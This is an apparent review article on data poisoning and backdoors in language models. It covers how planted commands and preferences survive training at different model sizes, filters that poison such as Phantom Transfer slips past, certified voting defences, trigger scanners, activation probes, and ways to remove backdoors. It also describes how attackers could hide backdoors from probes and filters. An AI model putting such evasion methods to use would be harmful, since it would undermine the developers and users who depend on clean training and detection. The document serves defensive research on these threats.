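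The results fit this explanation, but they don't establish that post-training erased the demonstrations. The base models hardly ever wrote the command in the test format after either kind of demonstration, so the behaviour may never have carried over from the example conversations to the agent's own format. Greater variety may also have helped the stated rules, which came in 50 styles of document, compared with 20 for the demonstrations.

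Behaviour planted through demonstrations sometimes survives later training. Zhang and colleagues used demonstrations for all four of their behaviours, and three persisted. Producing gibberish after a trigger is much simpler than writing an exact command, which may be why it depended less on the form of the poison.

### Fewer poisoned documents

The main experiments used far more poison than the 250 documents that planted gibberish. They used about 500,000 poisoned documents at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, averaging roughly 200 tokens each. At the pass rates Graf and colleagues measured, an attacker would need to post more than 12 million website comments to get that many into a dataset.

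Hu and colleagues also tried smaller amounts of poisoned data with the 4-billion-parameter model and the rare string as the trigger, training one model at each amount. After all training stages, the 32-attempt success rate was 20.0% with the full amount, 0.8% with 50,000 documents and 1.4% with 2,500. The 1.4% rate corresponds to about 22 successes in 32,000 attempts. The same tasks without the trigger produced no successes, so the effect is real but very weak.

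With 250 documents, the backdoor never worked in five runs across all three model sizes. These documents were much shorter than those in Souly and colleagues' experiments, so 2,500 of them is a fairer comparison by tokens, but the success rate was still only 0.0% to 1.4%. A number of documents that is enough to plant gibberish in a base model may therefore not be enough to plant a specific action in a finished agent. Nobody has yet tested the most successful combination, the ordinary path in the largest model, with any amount between 250 documents and the full 500,000.

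The smaller experiments also make it less certain that larger models are more vulnerable at lower poison rates. With 50,000 documents, the rare string, and a dataset roughly in proportion to each model's size, the success rate was 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. These are single runs, and the seeds made a large difference elsewhere, so they don't refute the trend in the main experiments.

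### Brand preferences that faded

Graf and colleagues found the opposite relationship with model size. They planted brand preferences, such as Citroen over Renault, in models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. For each pair of rivals, they wrote 60 short questions with answers favouring one brand, used 40 as poison and kept 20 for testing. After pretraining, they fine-tuned the models on clean conversations and safety examples.

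The researchers compared the probability a model gave to an answer favouring the planted brand with the probability it gave to the same answer with the names swapped, rather than asking the model to write answers. The score is how often the answer favouring the planted brand had the higher probability. The table gives the increase in this score over a clean model of the same size, in percentage points, when 0.1% of the pretraining tokens were poisoned. The last column, calculated from the other two, is the share of the increase that remained after later training.

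| Parameters | Increase after pretraining | Increase after fine-tuning | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

Fine-tuning removed more of the preference from larger models, though the figures for the two largest are too close to zero to rank. When the poisoned data had no labels marking questions and answers, the smallest model still had a 9.0-point increase in the preference after fine-tuning, while the largest had none.

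The decline was much less clear at 0.001% poison, where the increase after fine-tuning was 1.8 points in the smallest model and 2.3 in the largest. The retained share still fell, but partly because the larger models had learned a stronger preference in pretraining. With only 20 test questions for each pair of brands, differences of a point or two are weak evidence.

### Why the two trends differ

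The experiments differ in almost every respect that could matter.

| | Hu and colleagues | Graf and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Planted behaviour | A command after a trigger | A preference without a trigger |
| Model sizes | 0.6 to 4 billion | 65 million to 1.3 billion |
| Pretraining tokens | 100 billion at every size | About 40 per parameter |
| Poisoned text | About 500,000 varied documents | 40 short texts for each pair of brands |
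| Post-training | Fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning | Fine-tuning |
| Measure | Commands the model writes | Probabilities of prepared answers |
| Effect of greater size | More of the behaviour | Less of the behaviour |

Zhang and colleagues found that their triggered attack on refusals disappeared after later training, while the preferences they planted persisted in models with up to 7 billion parameters, with no clear relationship to model size. This doesn't fit well with the idea that triggered behaviours survive because clean data never contains the trigger, while general preferences fade because ordinary training keeps adjusting them. Graf and colleagues took their three pairs of brands from Zhang and colleagues and used the same kind of probability comparison, but in their experiment the preferences largely faded.

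The form of the poison explains differences in the strength of its effect better than it explains whether the effect grows or shrinks with model size. Even Hu and colleagues' demonstrations worked better in the largest model than in smaller ones when the trigger was an ordinary path. With that trigger, stating the rule raised success at every model size. Graf and colleagues' unlabelled texts, which look most like ordinary prose, faded more than the others in large models.

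Repetition may matter more. At 0.1% poison, Graf and colleagues' largest model trained on about 52 million poisoned tokens drawn from only 40 short texts. The texts were roughly 60 tokens each, so the model must have trained on every one about 20,000 times, compared with about 1,000 times for the smallest model. The larger models may have tied the preference to the wording of those texts, so that it carried over poorly to the conversation format used after fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues' models had less opportunity to do this because their documents were varied, but neither paper tests this explanation.

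The measure may also exaggerate the fading. Graf and colleagues tested each base model in the format of its poison and each fine-tuned model in a new conversation format, so the retained share reflects both forgetting and the change of format. They also stopped after supervised fine-tuning. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) tracked the extra probability that a 1-billion-parameter model assigned to documents it had trained on once. Supervised fine-tuning reduced this trace to 70% of its original size, but it recovered to 90% after DPO and stayed near that level after reinforcement learning. The result concerns traces of documents rather than preferences, but it shows that a measurement taken after fine-tuning alone can understate what remains at the end.

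The 32-attempt measure doesn't explain why Hu and colleagues' results point the other way, because their single-attempt figures also rise with size.

The contents of the post-training data are probably a large part of the explanation. Conversations that teach an assistant to give balanced answers may weaken a brand preference even if they never mention the brands. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), supervised fine-tuning on a nearly balanced set of examples cancelled partisan preferences of different strengths in an 8-billion-parameter model, while a combination of DPO and reinforcement learning preserved more of the preference. Hu and colleagues' command-line data contained nothing comparable that would discourage their planted command.

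This could explain why preferences fade, but not why they fade more in larger models, unless, for example, larger models learn the balanced style more thoroughly. The training settings could also produce this pattern. Graf and colleagues, like Bowen and colleagues, used one learning rate for every size, which may have affected small and large models differently. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026), changing only the learning rate and batch size turned a 33-point loss of earlier abilities into a gain of about half a point, and the model also learned the new task better. But Hu and colleagues also used the same settings for every size, so shared settings can't be the whole explanation.

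Research on ordinary abilities gives no reason to favour either trend. *CapTrack* (2026) found no consistent relationship between a model's size and how much it forgot in post-training. Whether larger models forgot more or less, and by how much, depended on the ability and the training method. Extrapolating either trend to models hundreds of times larger would be unwise.

### An experiment that would decide

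Researchers could separate these explanations by planting four behaviours in the same series of models: the command with and without a trigger, and the brand preference with and without a trigger. Each would need the same number of varied documents and repetitions. If the triggered versions of both behaviours survived better in larger models and the untriggered versions faded, the trigger would be the cause. If both versions of the preference faded and both versions of the command survived, the kind of behaviour would matter more.

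The researchers would then post-train two copies of each base model, one with balanced product comparisons and one without, using a learning rate chosen separately for each size. They would need to measure both written answers and probabilities, using the same conversation format throughout. To test the base models fairly, they could briefly fine-tune them on the format alone. They would also need several seeds at each size, because Hu and colleagues' results varied so much.

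Researchers could first swap the post-training data between the two sets of existing base models, which would take much less computation than pretraining new ones. Hu and colleagues' largest model took four and a half days to pretrain on 16 processors, but less than eight hours to fine-tune on eight. If the brand preferences survived Hu and colleagues' post-training in the larger models, the data or settings would account for much of the difference.

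Neither experiment would show what happens in the largest commercial models. Between pretraining and post-training, those models often go through a stage in which developers give more weight to high-quality text. Hu and colleagues note that the effect of this stage on poison is unknown. Zhang and colleagues propose that developers add harmless backdoors to their own pretraining data at several poison rates and check which ones still work in the finished model. Only the companies that train such models could do this, but it would measure how well backdoors persist at the size and with the training methods of commercial models.

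## Detecting and limiting poisoned data

Some defences, such as comparing annotators' labels, hashing downloaded images or capping each user's ratings, apply to only one source of data. Others apply to data from any source, and developers can use them to filter data before training, limit each example's influence during training, or test the finished model.

### Records of where data came from

A provenance record lists where each piece of data came from, who supplied it and who later changed it. In May 2025 guidance on AI data security, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies recommended keeping such records and using cryptographic hashes and digital signatures to detect changes.

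These checks catch someone who alters a stored dataset. They don't catch a contractor who submits poisoned answers under their own name, or a web page that was already poisoned when the crawler saved it, because the record is accurate in both cases.

Provenance is more useful once someone has found poison. If a developer traces ten poisoned answers to one contractor, it can discard that contractor's other 5,000 answers without having to detect poison in each one. An attacker can avoid this by spreading the poison across many sources. If 250 poisoned comments are on 250 websites, finding one does little to help the developer find the rest.

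### Looking for text that stands out

Outlier removal assumes that poisoned examples differ measurably from clean ones. Many methods use a neural network to turn each example into a list of numbers, then remove examples that lie far from the others or form a small separate cluster. Loss filtering removes texts that a trained model predicts badly. A third approach uses a language model to flag texts that look suspicious.

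Filtering out text with high loss would easily catch the gibberish documents that Souly and colleagues used. They drew the random tokens from a vocabulary of about 200,000, so even the best possible predictor would have a perplexity of roughly 200,000 on that part of the text. But a strict limit on loss would also remove tables, unusual code and text in rare languages, and it would keep fluent false claims because their loss is ordinary.

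Suppose a dataset has a billion documents, 250 of them poisoned, and a filter catches 90% of the poisoned documents while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the clean ones. It flags 225 poisoned documents and about a million clean ones. That is too many to read, but the developer could discard everything flagged and lose only about 0.1% of the data. This would leave 25 poisoned documents, fewer than the 100 with which Souly and colleagues' attack failed.

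For pretraining data, missing poisoned documents matters more than flagging clean ones by mistake. An attacker who expected this filter could publish ten times as many documents. If the poisoned documents were fluent and the filter caught only 6% of them, 235 of the original 250 would remain.

### Poison that a fully informed filter misses

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) made fine-tuning data that defeats such filters. They told Gemma 3 to love a target, such as the United Kingdom, and to answer general instructions briefly. They then removed every answer that matched any of about 100 word patterns related to the target, or in which a second model detected any favourable sentiment. The remaining answers looked harmless, such as a temperature converted to Fahrenheit.

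Models trained on these answers still named the target much more often when asked for their favourite things. This happened even when the teacher and the trained model were unrelated, as when answers from Gemma 3 influenced OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

The researchers report that the attack survived 11 defences, although one was a control that removed 10% of the examples at random. Filters that compared word frequencies or used a judging model found less than 6% of the poisoned examples for every target, and wrongly flagged a similar share of clean examples. Telling the judging model the target and exactly how the attack worked hardly helped.

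The same two filters did well on visible poison, and each found every example containing an unusual trigger word. A judge told what to look for also found all the poison in several subtler attacks from earlier research.

The table shows how often GPT-4.1 mini named the target after training on the filtered data. In the last column, another model had paraphrased every answer.

| Target | 10% removed at random | Fully informed judge | Paraphrasing |
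|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 66% | 46% | 32% |
| Ronald Reagan | 78% | 68% | 24% |
| Stalin | 59% | 55% | 22% |
| United Kingdom | 36% | 32% | 52% |

Paraphrasing cut the effect by more than half for three of the four targets, though it didn't stop the attack and the figure for the United Kingdom went up. Draganov and colleagues call the reductions marginal, which understates how much paraphrasing helped. The test had only 50 questions per target, so small differences mean little.

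The four outlier methods tested failed, which is unsurprising because the whole dataset was poisoned in most of the experiments, leaving no clean majority for the poison to stand out from. The attack's success also depended on the percentage of poisoned examples. A mixture of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked about as well as one of 4,000 and 6,000, which was also 40% poisoned. A contractor who supplied 1% of the data probably couldn't use this attack, but someone who published a complete dataset could.

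### Testing a dataset on its own

A developer can also train a small model on a new batch of data and check how it behaves. Clarke and colleagues found that clean data can activate poison, so the auditor has to test the batch in the mixture the developer will use.

One way to check a batch of data for poison is to train one model on the full mixture and another on everything except that batch, then compare the two. With 20 suppliers, leaving out each in turn takes 21 training runs. This would miss poison that two suppliers both provide, because removing either supplier's data leaves the other's copy in place. Testing every combination of suppliers would take more than a million runs.

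An audit can also go out of date. A batch that was harmless in last year's mixture may create a backdoor when the developer adds clean examples of the same kind. Developers therefore need to repeat the audit when the other data changes, even if the batch stays the same.

The auditor also has to find a prompt that brings out the behaviour. In Clarke and colleagues' experiment with a grading-script instruction, a different but similar instruction produced misaligned answers 9.5% of the time, compared with 5.0% for the untrained model. Trying many variations on the prompts in the training data may therefore reveal signs of the behaviour even if none of them is the exact prompt.

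Clarke and colleagues suggest removing features that identify the source of an example, such as a supplier's template, before mixing the data. They ran nine versions of their German experiment with the names removed from all the examples, and the models stopped answering in German in all nine. But they knew that a name was the trigger, and they haven't tested the suggestion on real data from several suppliers.

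### Splitting the data and taking a vote

Certified defences guarantee that a certain number of poisoned examples can't change a particular prediction, whatever those examples contain. They do this without trying to recognise the poison. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) provides this guarantee by splitting the training data into separate parts, training one model on each part and letting the models vote.

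If the winning class has n₁ votes, the runner-up has n₂ and ties go to the winner, the prediction is safe against

(n₁ − n₂)/2

affected models, rounded down. Suppose 250 models vote 140 to 80, with 30 votes for other classes. The attacker does the most damage by turning votes for the winner into votes for the runner-up, which narrows the gap of 60 by two each time. After 30 such changes, the vote is 110 to 110 and the winner keeps the tie. If each changed label can affect only one model, no 30 changed labels can alter the result. With 31, the vote could become 109 to 111.

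Levine and Feizi break ties using a fixed order of the classes, so a winner that comes later in that order would be safe against only 29 changes. They assign each example to a part using a hash of its contents, so adding a poisoned example doesn't move any other examples and affects only one model.

Changing a label can affect two models because the hash includes the label, so the example may move from one part of the training data to another. For attackers who can change only labels, Levine and Feizi use a variant that assigns examples by their inputs alone, so each changed label affects one model. Every model in this variant also learns from all the inputs without their labels, which makes the models much more accurate but requires the inputs to be clean.

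The table gives their results on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images. The last column shows how many changes the guarantee covers for at least half of the test images.

| Attacker can change | Models | Accuracy without poison | Changes covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole examples | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| Whole examples | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| Whole examples | 1,000 | 44.5% | None |
| Labels only | 50 | 90.9% | 25 |
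| Labels only | 250 | 90.3% | 124 |
| Labels only | 1,000 | 89.0% | 392 |

More models allow a larger possible margin, but each has less data to learn from. When the attacker could change whole examples, going from 50 models to 250 made both accuracy and the guarantee worse. Even the best result for labels, 392, is well below the roughly 1,000 that Jha and colleagues changed to plant their backdoor in the same dataset. The guarantee therefore doesn't rule out their attack, though the attack might still fail against the vote.

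Training takes moderately more computation because each example goes to only one model. On one processor, the total training time for the general version rises from about 75 minutes with 50 models to 300 minutes with 1,000. The increase in computation is larger when the system is in use, since every model must run for each prediction.

According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), the guarantee also covers backdoors, provided the trigger doesn't already fool models trained on clean data. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) improves on the method by using each part of the data to train several models.

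*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a learner needs n clean examples to get an input right, the number of poisoned examples that a dataset of N examples can tolerate is roughly proportional to N/n. If so, partition aggregation is within a constant factor of the best possible defence when it uses the most data-efficient learner.

This method isn't suited to pretraining a large language model. A guarantee against 250 added documents needs at least 500 models, all of which agree. Dividing the 260 billion tokens that Souly and colleagues used for their largest model among 500 models would give each one 520 million. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 26 million parameters, while theirs had 13 billion. The more accurate variant can't be used either, because the labels in web text come from the text itself, which the developer can't assume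 is clean.

Voting also works best when there is a short list of possible answers. Two language models can write equally good replies with hardly a word in common. The models could vote on each token, but an attacker might need to change only one token to alter the rest of the reply. Voting is more practical for a classifier, such as a spam filter, with plenty of data for each model.

### Searching a finished model for triggers

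If poisoned data gets through, the developer can look for a backdoor in the trained model. The developer can't try every possible input, but can use the model itself to generate inputs that might trigger it. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) found that backdoored models often memorise the poisoned examples and repeat them when given only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message.

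Their scanner collects 510 outputs from the model, using different settings for how it picks each token, and looks for strings that recur. It then places pieces of those strings in front of ordinary questions and gives each piece a score, which in simplified form is

γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × log-probability of the usual answer.

The constants γ, δ and ζ weight the three terms, and a low score is suspicious. Attention measures how much the model uses the candidate when it processes the rest of the prompt. A backdoored model tends to process the trigger almost separately from the rest. Entropy measures how varied the model's possible answers are, and it falls sharply if the trigger always produces the same reply. The last term falls when the candidate makes the usual answer unlikely.

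The scanner tests the ten lowest-scoring candidates to see whether they change the model's answers. It found 36 of 41 backdoors that made a model repeat a fixed hostile sentence, and a working trigger in five of six models that wrote insecure code. In most failures, the scanner had discarded the trigger while narrowing the candidates.

The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. This is encouraging, but the sample is small. A scanner that wrongly flags 21% of clean models would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of flagging none of the 13.

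The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger. In one small model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the original trigger could produce harmful answers. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train the model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger, which would remove this advantage.

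The scanner can search for a backdoor without knowing what it does, but the claim that it needs no such knowledge doesn't hold for the final test, which used one measure for fixed replies and another for insecure code. A backdoor that subtly favoured a company would need its own measure. All the backdoors came from fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether a model would repeat a few hundred documents from its pretraining data in the same way.

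Another experiment casts doubt on the memorisation step for triggers that aren't fixed strings. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. Only one of 512 sampled outputs was related to the backdoor. However, the samples were just 30 tokens long and all used the same settings, so the experiment didn't test the full scanner.

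In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) assumed that the defender knows which behaviour to look for but not what triggers it. They built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Methods that gradually adjusted a prompt until the model misbehaved never found the planted trigger, but did find other strings that got past the model's safeguards.

Trying tokens one by one worked better. Hughes and colleagues added each of about 24,000 random tokens, and the planted trigger, to about 150 prompts. The trigger was the most effective candidate in 14 of 28 configurations and among the top three in 17. But the researchers had put it on the list and knew where in the prompt it belonged. A real defender could try all of Llama 3's roughly 128,000 tokens, which would mean generating about 19 million answers with 150 prompts. If the trigger were two arbitrary tokens, there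 would be about 16 billion candidates.

A string that changes a model's behavior may not have been planted. In one model used as a safety classifier, 97% of the random tokens tested made it call harmful requests safe. Hughes and colleagues measured how closely the model's parameters and the input interact in producing a refusal. Planted triggers weakened this interaction more than other effective strings did, which let the researchers tell most of the triggers apart. They set the cut-off at 0.70 of the normal value in their method section but used 0.80 in their results, so the measure needs a test on new models with the cut-off fixed in advance.

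None of this helps much when the trigger is a topic. Some of the ToxScreen models wrote negatively about Elon Musk whenever he came up, with no special word in the prompt. A defender would have to suspect that Musk was the trigger before testing for it. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to use the model's internals to identify triggers that depend on meaning, such as the year being 2028. They succeeded with simple backdoors but failed in more realistic cases, even though they knew what the backdoor did.

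The LessWrong post *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* argues that nobody can defend against a good backdoor without knowing the attacker's aim, because models have countless harmless behaviours that work the same way, such as replying in Spanish when told to. Bullwinkel and colleagues' results are a partial counterexample, since a model that answers every question with the same hostile sentence is suspicious whatever the attacker wanted. The post's argument is stronger for behaviour that would look normal in another context.

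### Watching a model's activations

An operator can also watch the model in use for signs that a trigger is present, without finding the trigger in advance. The usual tool is a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations (the numbers the model computes as it processes a prompt). *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that probes have detected, with an AUROC above 99%, when backdoored test models were about to misbehave. This means a probe scored a triggered prompt higher than an ordinary one more than 99% of the time.

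A probe with a low false-positive rate can still produce many false alarms. If one request in a million contains a trigger and the probe wrongly flags one in a thousand, an operator will see about a thousand false alarms for each real one. The probe results also come from models that researchers had backdoored in known ways, and an attacker who knew about the probe could train a backdoor to avoid it.

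Hughes and colleagues similarly trained models to keep their activations on clean prompts close to those of the original model, which should hide the backdoor from methods that look for changes in activations. Excluding the largest models, where training failed, the backdoor for negative sentiment worked on about 68% of triggered prompts. The backdoor for harmful requests worked on only 9%, compared with 39% under normal training. Hiding a backdoor this way can therefore make it much less effective, but doesn't always. They didn't report whether the backdoors that still worked escaped a detector.

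A probe that looks for signs of harmful requests could miss those that contain an attacker's trigger. The neuron-pruning paper reports that adding a trigger to a harmful request makes the model represent it much like a harmless one.

A signal that reveals a backdoor may not provide a way to switch it off. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied backdoors that made models with 1 and 8 billion parameters switch from English to French or German. Some internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but didn't necessarily control the language. Suppressing certain other features stopped the switch.

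### Removing a backdoor without knowing the trigger

Further training on clean data is the simplest way to try to remove a backdoor, but its effect is hard to predict. Souly and colleagues planted their language-switching backdoor using three different mixtures of poisoned and clean data. All three versions worked almost every time at first, then faded at different speeds during clean training. One faded faster than another early on but was stronger after 3,000 steps. A developer therefore can't be sure from the early decline how much of a backdoor will remain later.

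Training a model against known bad behaviour can make backdoors harder to detect. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that *Sleeper Agents* found this effect with adversarial training, which uses prompts chosen to provoke the behaviour.

In a newer defense, the defender plants backdoors with known triggers and then trains the model to ignore those triggers. Lin, Yu and colleagues report in *Backdoor Collapse* that the model represents known and unknown backdoors in similar ways, so training that removes one can also remove the other. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* reports that a related method cut the number of attention components focused on the attacker's trigger to about 20%. Average attention to the trigger fell much less, from 0.37 to 0.28 in one model and from 0.48 to 0.43 in another. Neither measure directly shows how often the backdoor still works.

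Pruning deletes parts of the network, on the assumption that a backdoor occupies a small area. Hughes and colleagues found some support for this with backdoors that bypass refusals. Removing half of the attention components reduced the attack success rate from about 21% to 10%, but the model's score on a general knowledge test also fell by about a quarter. With sentiment backdoors, removing 90% of the network raised the success rate from 46% to between 61% and 81%, while the general knowledge score fell to the level of guessing.

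### What Microsoft discloses

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends using its scanner alongside secure systems for building and deploying models, testing before release, monitoring in use, and procedures to find and fix problems quickly. The scanner needs the model's files, so customers can't run it on a model they can reach only through an online service.

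Microsoft also says it scans high-visibility models in Foundry, its platform for AI models, for malware. That scan looks for malicious code in a model's files, not for backdoors in its parameters. Microsoft presents the backdoor scanner as research and doesn't say whether it uses the scanner on models it hosts or builds. The post also doesn't cover how the company screens its own training data or how much planted poison its checks catch.

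A company has reason to keep its filters secret, because attackers could use the details to get past them. It could still publish how well the filters work. If it tested its training with harmless backdoors, as *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* proposes, it could report what share of the planted documents got past its filters.
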